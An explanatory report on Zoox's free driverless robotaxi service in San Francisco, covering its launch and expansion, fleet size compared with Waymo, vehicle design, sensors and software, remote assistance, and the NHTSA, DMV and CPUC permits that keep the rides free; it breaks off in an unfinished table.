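# Zoox's free driverless rides in San Francisco

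## What Zoox launched in San Francisco, and when

On 18 November 2025, Zoox, which Amazon owns, began offering the public free rides in San Francisco in small electric vehicles with no driver or driver's seat. Riders join a waiting list through the Zoox app and, once admitted, order trips from their phones. At first, they could travel only within a few central neighbourhoods. By early December 2026, the service covered most of the city, but rides there were still free and the waiting list remained.

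Driverless rides were already familiar in San Francisco. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, won permission to charge for them there in August 2023, according to an Associated Press report in Newsday. Zoox entered as a competitor, with a vehicle that nobody on board could drive manually.

### The company and its vehicle

A robotaxi is a self-driving vehicle that carries passengers on request with no human driver on board. Most robotaxis on American roads began as ordinary cars and still have steering wheels and pedals. Waymo (2021), for example, sent its first San Francisco riders Jaguar I-PACEs, an electric model on general sale, fitted with Waymo's own driving equipment. Zoox instead designed a purpose-built robotaxi with no driver's controls. It seats up to four passengers facing each other and can travel in either direction.

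Companies and reporters also use "purpose-built" more loosely. Hoodline's *Waymo’s Ojai Robotaxis Hit SF, LA and Phoenix Streets* (2026) applies the word to Waymo's newest vehicle, an electric minivan, because Waymo developed it for ride-hailing rather than private ownership. Waymo's commercial fleet now includes about 300 of these minivans, some of them in San Francisco, according to AutoTechInsight's *Waymo opens Ojai robo-taxi to all riders in three US markets* (2026). The common contrast between Zoox's special vehicle and Waymo's adapted cars therefore still holds for most, but no longer all, of Waymo's fleet. Mint's *Amazon’s toaster-shaped robotaxis are hitting the road* (August 2026) describes Zoox's robotaxis as the first to offer rides without standard driver features such as pedals and a dashboard. Tesla followed in September 2026, launching the Cybercab, a two-seater without a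 steering wheel, in Austin, Texas.

Jesse Levinson and Tim Kentley-Klay founded Zoox in 2014, according to Zoox's (2026) press timeline. In 2020 Amazon announced that it had agreed to buy the company and would run it as a standalone business, with Aicha Evans staying on as chief executive and Levinson as chief technology officer. Reports put the price at $1.2 billion or $1.3 billion. Zoox first showed its vehicle to the public that December, six months after the deal. Axios' *Zoox unveils a modern stagecoach for the driverless era* gave its length as 12 feet.

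### From safety drivers to public riders

Zoox has tested self-driving technology in San Francisco since 2017, for most of that time in converted cars. California authorized the company in 2016 to test with safety drivers, who sit at the wheel ready to take over. In 2017, one of its cars drove itself around a loop of downtown San Francisco, and Zoox then expanded its testing in the city. Another state permit, in 2018, let it carry passengers with a safety driver present.

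Zoox's purpose-built robotaxi first ran on public roads in 2023, in Las Vegas and in Foster City, the Bay Area city where Zoox has its headquarters. San Francisco was the third city. Wessling (2024), in *Zoox now testing its robotaxis in San Francisco*, reported on 12 November that trials had begun in SoMa, the South of Market district, with Zoox employees as the only passengers. The converted cars, which Wessling identified as Toyota Highlanders, remained in use as test vehicles with safety drivers. Zoox has therefore driven in San Francisco since 2017, but its robotaxi did not arrive there until 2024.

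Nearly a year later, Zoox extended its rides to friends and family of its employees. The local advocacy group GrowSF noted the change in *Zoox Launches Select Passenger Rides in San Francisco* (24 October 2025), citing The San Francisco Standard. GrowSF welcomed Zoox as the city's second meaningful competitor to Waymo, after Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary that stopped serving San Francisco in 2023.

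Zoox began offering rides to the public in San Francisco on Tuesday 18 November. CNA reported that day that the company was inviting people from its waiting list to try the service in South of Market, the Mission District and the Design District. Zoox calls these early riders Explorers. They ride free and give feedback in return, which helps Zoox refine the experience before it carries more people, according to The Robot Report's *Zoox offers its first public autonomous rides in San Francisco* (2025). Zoox had opened free rides to the public in Las Vegas in September.

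The launch therefore changed who could ride, but it changed little on the streets, since the same kind of vehicle had been driving around SoMa for a year. Zoox had about 50 of these vehicles across both cities at the time, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Amazon's Zoox offers free robotaxi rides in San Francisco*.

### How the service grew in 2026

On 24 March 2026, Zoox announced that it would quadruple its San Francisco service area, starting that spring, to include the eastern half of the city. Los Angeles Times' *Zoox robotaxis to roam in more San Francisco neighborhoods* (2026) listed the Marina District, North Beach, Chinatown and Pacific Heights among the additions. At the same time, Zoox announced an expansion in Las Vegas and robotaxi testing in Austin and Miami. In a statement reprinted in CleanTechnica's *Zoox Hits Big Milestone* (2026), Zoox called the combined plans its most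 important service expansion yet.

Not everyone on the list could ride in the new area right away. ABC7 News' *Zoox is expanding to more neighborhoods in San Francisco. Here's where* (2026) reported that employees would ride there first and Explorers afterwards. Zoox had followed the same order when it first opened in the city, and is doing so again in Santa Monica, where in November 2026 it put its first purpose-built vehicles on the road for employees and their friends and families. A public waiting list is to come in 2027.

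On 10 March, CoStar News' *Amazon robotaxi unit plans to boost exposure through San Francisco storefront* (2026) described Zoox's planned storefront as a way to stand out in a crowded field. The storefront opened downtown in May as the Rider Lounge, where visitors can look inside a vehicle or board a demonstration ride. In June Zoox added free trips from the lounge to eight restaurants and to landmarks such as the Painted Ladies, a row of Victorian houses.

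The lounge also appears to have given people a way to get a ride without using the waiting list. The Argentine newspaper La Nación describes a mother and daughter who were sightseeing when they saw a vehicle outside. The mother had never heard of Zoox before, but they came back the next day and rode to the Ferry Building on the waterfront.

That article is also the likely source of a mistake about when the free rides began. La Nación published it on 3 October 2026 with an introduction announcing that a new Zoox service had started in San Francisco, and some accounts have since dated the launch to October. The body of the article says the free rides started in November, meaning November 2025. The article seems to be a Spanish version of a New York Times report of 9 September. Its quotations from Carly Wyatt, Zoox's head of communications and marketing, also appear in TechSpot's *Zoox is taking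 on Waymo in San Francisco with free rides* (2026), which came out on 11 September and links to the Times. The Spanish text also says that Zoox began charging in Las Vegas "last month", which fits September rather than October because those fares started in August. No known change to the San Francisco service dates from October 2026.

On 3 December 2026 the Chinese-language newspaper World Journal, citing the San Francisco Chronicle, reported that Zoox had extended its service that week to most of the city, including the large residential districts on the western side. According to the article, *自駕計程車Zoox舊金山服務範圍 擴及西區、灣景、Stern Grove*, only Explorers can use the added area for now. A company spokesperson said Zoox would put more vehicles on the road to meet demand.

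Explorers expanded from three neighbourhoods to most of San Francisco in a little over a year. The terms of the service changed much less, and Zoox had expected to be further along. At the launch it told the Los Angeles Times that it aimed to remove the waiting list in 2026. In December 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that Levinson expected paid rides to begin in Las Vegas in early 2026 and in San Francisco later that year. Las Vegas riders began paying in August. San Francisco rides are still free because Zoox lacks the state permits to charge for them. The company had also been late before. In 2024 it hoped to open Las Vegas to the public in early 2025, but did so that September. Given these delays, any date it gives for the next stage in San Francisco may also slip.

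### How large the service is

Zoox is still much smaller than Waymo. As of September 2026, Zoox had about 100 vehicles and gave around 10,000 rides a week in the United States, while Waymo had nearly 4,000 vehicles and gave more than 500,000 rides a week.

Zoox's numbers are national. They include Las Vegas, where riders were already paying by September, and may include other places. The Straits Times' *Amazon’s Zoox, Alphabet’s Waymo expand robotaxi services to more US cities*, a Reuters report of 2 September, says Zoox had also carried passengers free in Austin and Miami as part of its testing. The San Francisco service must therefore provide fewer than 10,000 rides a week, but it is hard to tell how many fewer. When the Los Angeles Times asked in March how many of the vehicles were in California, a Zoox spokesperson did not disclose the number.

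Zoox's totals have nonetheless risen quickly. Axios' *Zoox's big bet on robotaxis starts in Las Vegas* (2026) put them at nearly 1 million riders and more than 3 million miles across four cities in early August. By 21 November the company had passed 1 million riders, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Zoox launches its first robotaxi rides in L.A. County*. Waymo's fleet also seems to have grown since September, as Inc. Russia reported in November that a recall of Waymo's software covered more than 4,400 vehicles.

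| Date of report | Zoox, all cities | Waymo, all cities | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| November–December 2025 | about 50 vehicles; 1 million miles | over 2,000 vehicles; over 250,000 rides a week | Fortune; The Robot Report |
| March 2026 | nearly 100 vehicles; over 350,000 riders; nearly 2 million miles | more than 1,500 vehicles | Los Angeles Times |
| August 2026 | about 100 vehicles; nearly 1 million riders; over 3 million miles | roughly 4,000 vehicles; over 220 million miles | Axios; Mint |
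| September 2026 | about 100 vehicles; about 10,000 rides a week | nearly 4,000 vehicles; over 500,000 rides a week | La Nación; TechSpot |
| November 2026 | over 1 million riders | over 4,400 vehicles in a recall | Los Angeles Times; Inc. Russia |

(The March figure for Waymo is a loose minimum; Fortune had already given a higher one in December.)

Zoox's fleet doubled over the winter and then seems to have stopped growing. Reports in March, August and September all put it at about 100 vehicles, even as the company enlarged its San Francisco service area and began carrying people in more cities.

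Dividing rides by vehicles gives about 100 rides a week for each Zoox and about 125 for each Waymo, so Zoox's vehicles do not seem to be idle. The difference between the two rates means little, because the figures are round and either fleet may include vehicles that were out for testing or repair. But the rates do suggest that Waymo's lead comes mostly from having far more vehicles, and much less from keeping each one busier.

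Rider totals differ from ride totals because one Zoox trip can carry four riders. Between late March and early August, the company added roughly 600,000 riders in 19 weeks, or more than 30,000 a week. At September's rate of 10,000 rides a week, that would mean about three people per trip, which is possible for groups on the Las Vegas Strip but high for a taxi service as a whole. Ridership may also have dropped once Zoox began charging for Las Vegas trips, or the two figures may count different things. World Journal writes that about 1 million people have ridden in a Zoox. If the company counts repeat riders each time they ride, as seems likely, the number of different people is lower.

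## How a vehicle with no driver's seat drives itself

Zoox's robotaxi is a short, tall electric box with identical ends, sliding doors on both sides and two benches that face each other. A driving system made up of sensors, computers and software takes the driver's place. When the software cannot resolve a situation, it can request advice from a person in a control centre.

### The vehicle

The robotaxi is 3.63 metres long and 1.94 metres high, according to Zoox's *The robotaxi designed around you* (2025), a company brochure. That makes it about a metre shorter than Waymo's Jaguar I-PACEs. Its doors slide open like a subway train's, so they do not swing into a cyclist's path. All four wheels steer, which lets the vehicle turn in a circle 8.4 metres across. It often doesn't need to turn around, because either end can serve as the front. After dropping riders in a dead-end alley, for example,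 it can drive straight back out.

The vehicle has two drive modules, one at each end. Each has its own motor unit and a high-voltage battery under one of the benches, according to Zoox's *Law Enforcement Interaction Plan* (2025), written for police and fire crews. If one battery develops a minor fault, the other can power everything on board, but a fault in either battery that threatens safety shuts down the whole high-voltage system.

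The battery holds 133 kilowatt-hours, a capacity Axios described in 2020 as among the largest in the industry. Zoox expects up to 16 hours from a charge, which would mean an average of about 8 kilowatts for moving, cooling and computing. That is plausible in slow city traffic but not for a day at high speed. The vehicle weighs 2,650 kilograms, which is heavy for its size. Zoox's *Request for Exemption under 49 U.S.C. § 30114* (2025) gives a maximum loaded weight of 3,000 kilograms, which leaves about 350 kilograms for four riders and their bags.

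Zoox says its robotaxi can reach 75 mph in either direction. In San Francisco, however, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, or NHTSA (2025), the US agency that sets vehicle safety standards, restricted it in August 2025 to streets with speed limits of 25 mph or less. The agency also barred it from driving in heavy rain, heavy fog or winds above 25 mph, and on flooded roads. Such limits define the operating domain, which is the set of roads, speeds, hours and weather in which a company has designed its driving system to work and regulators allow it to. Zoox's domain includes moderate rain and light fog, which is important in a city as foggy as San Francisco. The 2025 permission expired in August 2026. Under a newer exemption, NHTSA can widen the limits in stages as the technology matures.

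### What the sensors measure

The robotaxi carries 18 cameras, 10 radars and 8 lidars, according to heise online's *Zoox Robotaxis in Operation in San Francisco*. Zoox's brochure lists the same three sensor types but not how many of each.

Cameras record colour and detail, which lets the software recognize brake lights, hand signals and painted lanes. They work poorly in darkness and glare, and a single camera gives only a weak measure of distance. Radar uses radio waves to measure an object's distance and speed, according to Zoox's (2025) guide to its test fleet. It works well in rain and fog but gives only a rough idea of shape. Lidar measures distance by timing the return of laser pulses, which produces a precise three-dimensional outline, although thick fog scatters the light. The Robot Report also lists long-wave infrared, which detects heat and can pick out a pedestrian in the dark.

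Zoox groups sensors in four pods, one at each corner of the vehicle. Each pod has a 270-degree field of view, and the vehicle's body blocks the rest. The views overlap a great deal. Three pods cover a distant cyclist ahead and to the left, for example, and the body blocks only the view from the opposite corner. Two pods cover the area close beside the middle of the vehicle. If any one pod fails, the others still cover every direction.

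That geometry supports the claim in Scale AI's *How Zoox Builds Autonomous Vehicles From the Wheels Up* that the vehicle could lose a pod and still perceive its full surroundings, though some places would then be covered by one pod instead of two. The vehicle has 18 cameras and 10 radars, and neither number divides evenly by four, so either the four pods differ or some sensors sit elsewhere on the body.

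Zoox says its sensors have a range of more than 150 metres in all directions. At 25 mph the robotaxi takes about 13 seconds to cover that distance. In its brochure, Zoox also promises a view "around corners". The sensors still need a clear line of sight, but a pod at the front corner of the vehicle passes the edge of a building or parked truck before the eyes of a driver sitting a metre or two further back would.

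### Passing a double-parked van

Suppose a Zoox robotaxi is climbing a two-way street in San Francisco and comes up behind a delivery van stopped in its lane. A cyclist is riding downhill towards them. To pass the van, the robotaxi must use part of the oncoming lane. Zoox has described the stages of its software in general terms, and the speeds and distances here are illustrative.

*The Zoox Safety Case Framework* (Zoox, 2026) divides the driving software into five functions: localization, perception, prediction, planning and control. Localization establishes where the vehicle is. Satellite positioning can be off by several metres between tall buildings, so self-driving companies generally compare sensor readings with a detailed map they prepared in advance. On this street, a good match would place the robotaxi in the uphill lane and show how much room it has on either side.

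Perception turns the raw readings into objects with a position, a size and a speed. Here it has to separate the van from the parked cars beside it, find the cyclist and notice anyone about to step off the kerb. It also has to work out why the van has stopped. The vehicle should wait behind a van at a red light, but a van with its hazard lights on and its rear doors open may stay for ten minutes. Because of the slope, a cyclist beyond the crest may not come into view until much closer than 150 metres.

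Prediction estimates where everything will go next. According to Amazon Science's *How the Zoox robotaxi predicts everything everywhere all at once*, the forecast extends up to eight seconds ahead and covers people and animals as well as vehicles. The cyclist might keep a straight line, brake or swing wide of the van, and the van's driver might climb out into the road. Too much certainty at this stage is dangerous. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025) attributes an April 2025 collision in Las Vegas to an "inaccurately confident" prediction of another car's behaviour.

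Planning then selects a path and a speed. If the robotaxi needs 20 metres of the oncoming lane to get round the van and back, the manoeuvre takes about four and a half seconds at 10 mph. A cyclist doing 15 mph covers 30 metres in that time, so the cyclist must be more than 50 metres away when the robotaxi pulls out, plus a safety margin. If the cyclist is only 40 metres away, waiting takes about six seconds and is clearly better. Control turns the chosen plan into commands for the motors, brakes and steering, and the sequence repeats as the scene changes.

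Outside this sequence, Zoox runs a separate collision check that examines the planned path using its own perception and algorithms, and can intervene if the path looks unsafe. The Next Web (2026) called this feature unusual and described it as having a veto over the main software. The separation matters because if the main perception system misses the cyclist, prediction and planning will both treat the lane as empty. A check that relied on the same list of objects would miss the cyclist too. But even a separate check can do little about something that no sensor has detected, such as a cyclist still hidden by the crest.

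Zoox's framework does not give the check's braking thresholds or say how often it intervenes. Outsiders also cannot read the full technical description that Zoox gave the government, because NHTSA withheld the attachments to the company's 2025 request. Federal Register (2026), the US government's journal of official notices, records that Zoox also sought confidential treatment for parts of a later application. The public has an outline of the driving system but lacks the measurements needed to judge how well each part works.

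### Testing without a steering wheel

Waymo drove millions of miles with people supervising before it ran cars without them. Zoox could not do the same in its robotaxi, which has no controls for a supervisor to use. Qi Hommes, a Zoox vice president, told Axios (*How Zoox decided its robotaxi was safe*, 2026) that the company had to rely on simulation and data instead of simply driving many miles.

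One kind of simulation starts from invented scenes. Engineers can set up a case, such as the van and the cyclist, and an optimization program searches different versions of it for the conditions most likely to end in a crash. Further tests concentrate on variations of those conditions. This method produces far more crashes than ordinary driving would, so Zoox weights the results by how often its real fleet meets each situation. If a simulated robotaxi crashed once in every 1,000 attempts at a manoeuvre that real vehicles faced once every 10,000 miles, the manoeuvre would contribute one expected crash per 10 million miles.

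A second kind of simulation replays recordings from real drives through the newest software, using machine learning to pick out rare and dangerous moments. But if the new software brakes earlier than the old software did, a recorded cyclist will still move as before unless the simulation also models the cyclist's reaction.

Zoox acknowledges that when situations are weighted by frequency, one that almost never happens barely moves the average, even if it could kill someone. The company therefore keeps a separate set of rare emergencies, many involving pedestrians and cyclists, in which the simulated robotaxi must do at least as well as a competent human driver. It uses closed courses to stage scenes that are hard to simulate accurately.

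The last step before release is testing on public roads in converted cars, with human drivers supervising the software. According to The Robot Report, these cars carry the same sensor hardware as the robotaxi, so they are useful for testing whether the software recognizes a double-parked van. They are less useful for testing how the robotaxi will move around the van, because the robotaxi has a different shape, steers with all four wheels and can drive in either direction.

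Zoox runs its simulation and model training on tens of thousands of graphics processors, according to AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business. Some of that work goes into foundation models, large AI models that engineers train on broad data and then adapt to particular tasks. AWS says Zoox trains them on camera, lidar and radar data to handle rare cases. *AWS re:Invent 2025*, a written summary of a talk about this work, gives jaywalkers and unusual objects as examples. A model first learns from tens of thousands of hours of driving. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, it produces several responses to a situation, and training favours those that score best.

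It is unclear whether that model already helps drive vehicles with riders on board, or whether Zoox uses it in safety testing. Generative models can produce new street scenes for a simulator, but Zoox does not mention them in its account of the safety framework, where it credits optimization and machine-learning-based sampling.

### Help from a person elsewhere

Remote assistance is advice that a person elsewhere gives a vehicle when its driving system cannot determine what to do. Zoox calls its version TeleGuidance and the people who provide it tacticians. Christopher Nalevanko, Zoox's general counsel, wrote to Senator Edward Markey on 3 March 2026 that all the tacticians work in the United States and hold driving licences. He said they monitor the fleet but give guidance only after the driving system requests it.

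NextDraft's *Me and My RC* quotes a New York Times description of what happens next when a vehicle meets unfamiliar roadworks. An alert appears at the side of a technician's screen, and the technician uses the mouse to draw a new route around the obstruction, which is sent to the vehicle. With the double-parked van, a tactician might confirm that the van is not about to move or suggest a path past it. The software then works out whether it can follow the advice safely, and still has to deal with the cyclist by itself.

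Zoox says the robotaxi remains fully responsible for every driving decision, so neither the riders nor the tactician becomes the driver. If the connection to the tactician drops, the vehicle can continue without it or pull over.

This division of labour makes delay less dangerous than it would be if someone were steering by video. Zoox's worst-case delay is 333 milliseconds, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office based on replies from seven companies. A robotaxi at 25 mph travels 3.7 metres in that time, roughly its own length. A remote driver with that delay could easily hit someone, but a tactician suggesting a route does not need to react so quickly, provided that the software rejects outdated advice.

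Markey's staff doubt that it always will. They cite a federal investigation of a Waymo car that illegally passed a school bus after a remote worker gave it incorrect information. Other driving systems could have the same problem, because they request help when their reading of the scene is uncertain, which is also when they are least able to recognize a wrong answer. A collision check may keep the vehicle from hitting something but would not necessarily keep it from breaking a traffic law on a clear road.

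In *Remote Assistants for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koopman, a specialist in self-driving safety, argues that companies use the idea of mere "assistance" to avoid accountability, by treating remote staff as having no part in safety because they are not driving. This criticism does not fully apply to Zoox's own framework. The company includes mistakes by tacticians and failures of their tools in its estimate of crash risk, which amounts to admitting that tacticians affect safety.

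All seven companies declined to tell Markey how often their robotaxis need help. Zoox must have kept a count, though, because NHTSA's 2025 conditions required monthly reports of every unplanned input from a remote assistant. The agency should therefore have up to a year of data on how independently Zoox's vehicles drive.

Those conditions also gave people more power over the robotaxi than the word "guidance" implies. A trained remote assistant had to be on duty at all times, ready to make any vehicle stop or pull over. NHTSA even permitted remote driving, though only for recovery, repositioning and other brief field work. Together with Zoox's 2025 guide for emergency crews, they set out who could do what:

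| Person | Can do | Cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| Rider | Speak to Zoox staff; open the doors from the touchscreen when it is safe | Steer or drive the vehicle |
| Remote staff | Suggest a route; order a stop; switch off autonomous mode | Steer through traffic during a normal ride |
| Zoox crew at the scene | Switch off autonomous mode; move a working vehicle out of the way | Release the parking brake for a tow |
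| Police and firefighters | Call Zoox; open the doors; push the vehicle if no Zoox crew is available | Switch off autonomous mode themselves |

A robotaxi that has lost power is the hardest to move. Zoox tells crews to put skates under all four wheels and winch the vehicle onto a flatbed truck, because towing it with its wheels on the ground would badly damage it. Police can push it with their cars' bumpers, but this risks breaking its sensors.

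### Purpose-built or converted?

Zoox accepts that awkwardness in return for freedom in the rest of the design. Its co-founder, Jesse Levinson, argued to Rogelberg (2025), in *Amazon’s ride-hailing exec wants to ‘move people around’ in robotaxis*, that the shape, layout and components of cars had been based on the needs of human drivers for a century. Without a driver, four people fit into a shorter vehicle, and nobody is squeezed in behind the front seats. The two ends can also be alike, so the vehicle doesn't have to turn round and has a second motor and steering system if the first has a problem.

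The new layout also lets Zoox use airbags that wrap around the riders and keep them apart in a collision, whichever way the vehicle is travelling. Amazon said in 2020 that the design gives all four seats the equivalent of five-star protection, while Zoox contends that most carmakers aim for that standard only in the front. These are the companies' own comparisons, and they cover protection during a crash, not whether the robotaxi avoids crashes better than a converted car.

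The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, defends the omission of steering wheels, pedals and mirrors, arguing that they reflect the assumption that a human is driving and do not in themselves define safety. For example, Zoox needs clean sensors more than a clear windscreen, so it treats its sensor-cleaning system as the equivalent of wipers. NHTSA has since exempted the robotaxi from parts of eight safety standards.

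Zoox also stresses that it can fix problems quickly because it develops the vehicle, software and service together and owns the whole fleet. Much of this advantage comes from ownership, since a company that owned a fleet of converted cars could also update their software or take them all off the road.

The strongest arguments for converting an existing car are speed and practicality. The car already has a manufacturer, spare parts and a safety record, and a company can keep a driver in the seat until the software improves. A self-driving vehicle that keeps the required human controls also needs no NHTSA approval, as Shepardson (2026) reported for Reuters. That approval can be hard to get. General Motors asked in 2018 to deploy up to 2,500 cars without steering wheels or brake pedals, withdrew the request in 2020, tried again in 2022 and gave up in 2024. Waymo's much larger fleet is consistent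 with the case for conversion, although Waymo also had a head start.

A union group, the Transportation Trades Department of the AFL-CIO (TTD, 2026), urged NHTSA to reject Zoox's application partly because hackers might interfere with a vehicle that no human can control. To address such concerns, Zoox encrypts data, uses a private wireless network and strictly limits who can log in, which reduces the risk but doesn't eliminate it. The objection applies to almost any robotaxi, though, because a steering wheel offers little protection when everyone on board is in the back seat.

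The missing controls make less difference to riders than they seem to. They matter more when someone needs to move a stopped vehicle, or when engineers need to test software they do not yet trust. Zoox still relies on its converted cars for those tests.

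## Which permits the rides need, and why they are free

Zoox's rides in San Francisco are free because its state permit to carry passengers bars it from charging fares. Three agencies regulate the service. NHTSA, the federal safety agency, decides whether a vehicle with no steering wheel may be on the road. The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether that vehicle may drive itself on the state's streets. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses limousine and ride-hailing companies, decides whether Zoox may carry passengers in it and charge them. NHTSA cleared Zoox for commercial service in July 2026. As of early December, the two state agencies had cleared it only for testing.

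### NHTSA: may this vehicle be on the road?

Car manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards. NHTSA does not approve new models before they go on sale, but it can investigate later. Zoox at first certified its robotaxi this way. NHTSA inspected two of the vehicles and, in December 2024, sent the company a report of several apparent violations. Zoox then asked for an exemption, which NHTSA granted on 4 August 2025 on condition that Zoox cover or remove any statement that the vehicle met all the standards. By then the robotaxi had been on public roads for about two years.

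A federal exemption lets a company use a vehicle that does not meet every safety standard. Zoox's 2025 exemption was for demonstrations, a type that NHTSA had until then given to imported vehicles. It came with 28 conditions, one of which barred Zoox from using the vehicles to earn fares. Zoox had already promised in its request that it would receive no revenue from fares through its app, but noted in a footnote that the law does not expressly prohibit commercial activity under such an exemption.

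In San Francisco, the robotaxi was also limited to roads with speed limits of up to 25 mph, compared with 40 mph in Foster City and 45 mph around Las Vegas. Zoox could run no more than 50 vehicles at a time until it had filed a report on a full month of operation, supplied further data and met NHTSA to discuss them. It had about 50 vehicles when the San Francisco rides began that November, so the cap may still have applied, although the company could have met the requirements by early autumn.

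The commercial exemption took effect on 31 July 2026 and lasts two years. NHTSA (2026) granted it after finding the vehicle at least as safe overall as one that meets all the standards. Reuters reported that Zoox may deploy up to 2,500 vehicles a year but cannot sell any to the public. The company had 105 vehicles at the time, so the limit will not restrict the San Francisco service for a long while.

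Zoox had built those 105 vehicles before the exemption existed, which raised a legal difficulty. On 30 July, NHTSA announced an interim rule that lets its administrator apply an exemption to vehicles already built. Without that rule, Zoox might have needed a new fleet before it could charge for rides.

Under the new exemption, Zoox must publish maps of where its vehicles operate, keep its remote operators in the United States and report crashes and inappropriate stops. NHTSA can widen the operating limits through Operational Authorizations, so it could, for example, raise the 25 mph limit in San Francisco without granting another exemption.

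NHTSA did not decide that the robotaxi drives well, because no federal standard sets out how well a driving system must perform. The agency wrote in its decision that it had "no authority to require a higher level of safety performance" when considering an exemption. Axios' *Zoox's regulatory win is a win for Tesla, too* (2026) explained that NHTSA asks, for example, whether the vehicle stops in as short a distance as a car with a brake pedal. That comparison does not test whether the software notices that it needs to stop. The agency can withdraw the exemption if serious problems appear, but California is mainly responsible for judging how well the robotaxi drives before Zoox can charge for rides there.

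### The DMV: may it drive itself here?

California permits self-driving cars in three steps. A company first tests with a safety driver, then tests without one, and finally applies for deployment, which means service beyond a testing programme. Zoox has permits for both kinds of testing but none for deployment.

A DMV permit can come with its own operating limits. In March 2025 the California DMV allowed Zoox to test without a driver in a part of SoMa bounded by Mission, 5th, Brannan and 15th streets, at any hour and at speeds up to 45 mph, in clear weather or light rain and fog. NHTSA's limit that August was lower, at 25 mph, and Zoox had to obey both. The DMV must have enlarged the area since, because the service now reaches most of the city.

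The rides are still legally a test. Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) quotes the state's definition of testing, which covers driving on public roads to assess, demonstrate and validate a driving system. The definition doesn't limit how many people may ride, so Zoox can serve most of a large city and still be testing, as long as the DMV approves the area and nobody pays.

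On 28 April 2026 the state approved new rules for these permits. They require 50,000 miles of testing in each of the first two phases for light vehicles and 500,000 for heavy trucks, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The heavier class begins at 10,001 pounds, and a fully loaded Zoox weighs about 6,600, so the company needs 50,000 miles in each phase.

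The mileage requirement should not delay Zoox. It already has a driverless testing permit, so its remaining mileage requirement is the second 50,000 miles, which a company must drive under that permit. Zoox had driven more than 3 million miles across four cities by August 2026. If only 2 per cent of those were driverless miles in California, that would be more than 60,000 miles.

The safety case will probably take more work. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a vehicle and the company's way of operating it are safe enough for the road. Zoox has published the framework for its safety case, but the DMV requires the case itself, covering at least 14 subjects, and may bring in outside experts to examine it. The law firm Covington (2026) contrasts this with the voluntary safety reports that NHTSA has encouraged companies to submit for nearly a decade, which the agency neither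 approves nor comments on.

Before granting a deployment permit, the DMV must also give public notice and find that the company has tested enough to show that its driving system poses no "unreasonable risk". The rules do not define that phrase, as Covington points out, so the DMV can refuse an applicant that has driven all the required miles. This lets the DMV respond to problems nobody foresaw when writing the rules, but makes the outcome hard for Zoox to predict.

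Some of the other provisions will require little change from Zoox. Remote assistants must hold a driving licence, for instance, and Zoox says its tacticians already do. But Zoox will have less freedom to change the service, because seven kinds of change, including changes to a vehicle's operating days, require an amended permit. Each amendment involves more paperwork and possibly more test miles.

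The DMV phased in parts of the new rules over several months. If Zoox applied for deployment in 2025, it did so under the old rules and may have had to add a safety case later.

Even with a deployment permit, Zoox could face new restrictions. In November 2026 the DMV banned Waymo, which has held such a permit for years, from California's freeways. *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Kelety, 2026) reports that the agency considered the cars an "imminent hazard" there after recent incidents. Waymo could still operate on other streets. Under the April rules, the DMV can also limit a company's fleet size, how fast its cars drive or the weather they drive in, so it can address a specific danger without shutting down the whole service.

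### The CPUC: may it carry passengers, and for money?

The CPUC regulates companies that carry passengers by prior arrangement. It created two pilot permits for self-driving vehicles in 2018 and two deployment permits in 2020. Its *Autonomous Vehicle Passenger Service Programs* explains what each permit allows, and its *Autonomous Vehicle Program Permits Issued* lists the companies that hold permits.

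| CPUC permit | Safety driver on board? | Fares allowed? | DMV permit needed | Zoox | Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drivered pilot | Yes | No | Testing with a driver | Holds | Holds |
| Driverless pilot | No | No | Driverless testing | Holds | Holds |
| Drivered deployment | Yes | Yes | Deployment | Lacks | Holds |
| Driverless deployment | No | Yes | Deployment | Lacks | Holds |

The fourth column shows why Zoox has to deal with the DMV as well as the CPUC. A company needs the DMV's deployment permit before it can charge for rides under the CPUC's deployment permit. If the DMV takes away a company's testing permit, its free rides have to stop.

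Zoox's own permit, the CPUC's *Class P Charter-Party Permit*, covers both pilot programmes and expires on 21 December 2027. It does not authorize Zoox to accept "any monetary compensation" for carrying people in test vehicles, which seems to exclude voluntary payments as well as fares. The permit also prohibits taxi meters and does not allow round-trip sightseeing tours. Zoox can presumably take visitors one way to the Painted Ladies, but it could not offer a tour that looped past them and back, even for free.

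The CPUC has had to adjust rules that it wrote for ordinary cars. In December 2024 it excused Zoox from parts of the standard vehicle inspection, because the robotaxi lacks some of the equipment on the checklist, but required the company to carry out equivalent inspections of its own. On 20 February 2025 it also exempted Zoox, for up to twelve months, from the requirement to give the agency a list of its vehicles with a commercial registration for each. Zoox's robotaxis had no such registrations because they ran on plates that the DMV provides to licensed manufacturers.

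Ten days after NHTSA granted the 2025 exemption, Zoox's general counsel sent the CPUC a new request about inspections (Nalevanko, 2025). Both state exemptions would have expired by February 2026 without renewal. Zoox kept carrying passengers, so the CPUC presumably extended the exemptions, unless Zoox had found a way to comply.

The CPUC limited both exemptions to the driverless pilot, so Zoox would need to meet the ordinary registration and inspection rules or get new exemptions before it could charge for rides.

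The CPUC is still revising its permit system. In 2025 it opened a new proceeding on self-driving passenger services because many issues remained unresolved, according to its *Order Instituting Rulemaking*. On 3 December 2026 the commissioners voted 5–0 to allow airport trips under all four permits, according to Teslarati's *Tesla, Zoox, Waymo get clear path for robotaxi airport pickups in California* (2026). Zoox could now offer free rides to San Francisco International Airport if the airport agreed and the DMV's approved area included the roads there. Despite Zoox's opposition, the decision also requires companies with driverless pilot permits to disclose publicly, in broad terms, where and when their vehicles can operate.

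### Why Las Vegas riders pay and San Francisco riders do not

Until the end of July 2026, Zoox faced two separate bans on fares in San Francisco. NHTSA's demonstration exemption prohibited fares everywhere, so Zoox could not have charged even with a full set of California permits. The CPUC's pilot permit also prohibited fares in California. The commercial exemption removed the federal ban, and Zoox started charging in Las Vegas on 10 August, ten days after the exemption took effect. The state ban remained in place in California.

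| Agency | Needed for free rides in San Francisco | Needed for paid rides in San Francisco |
|---|---|---|
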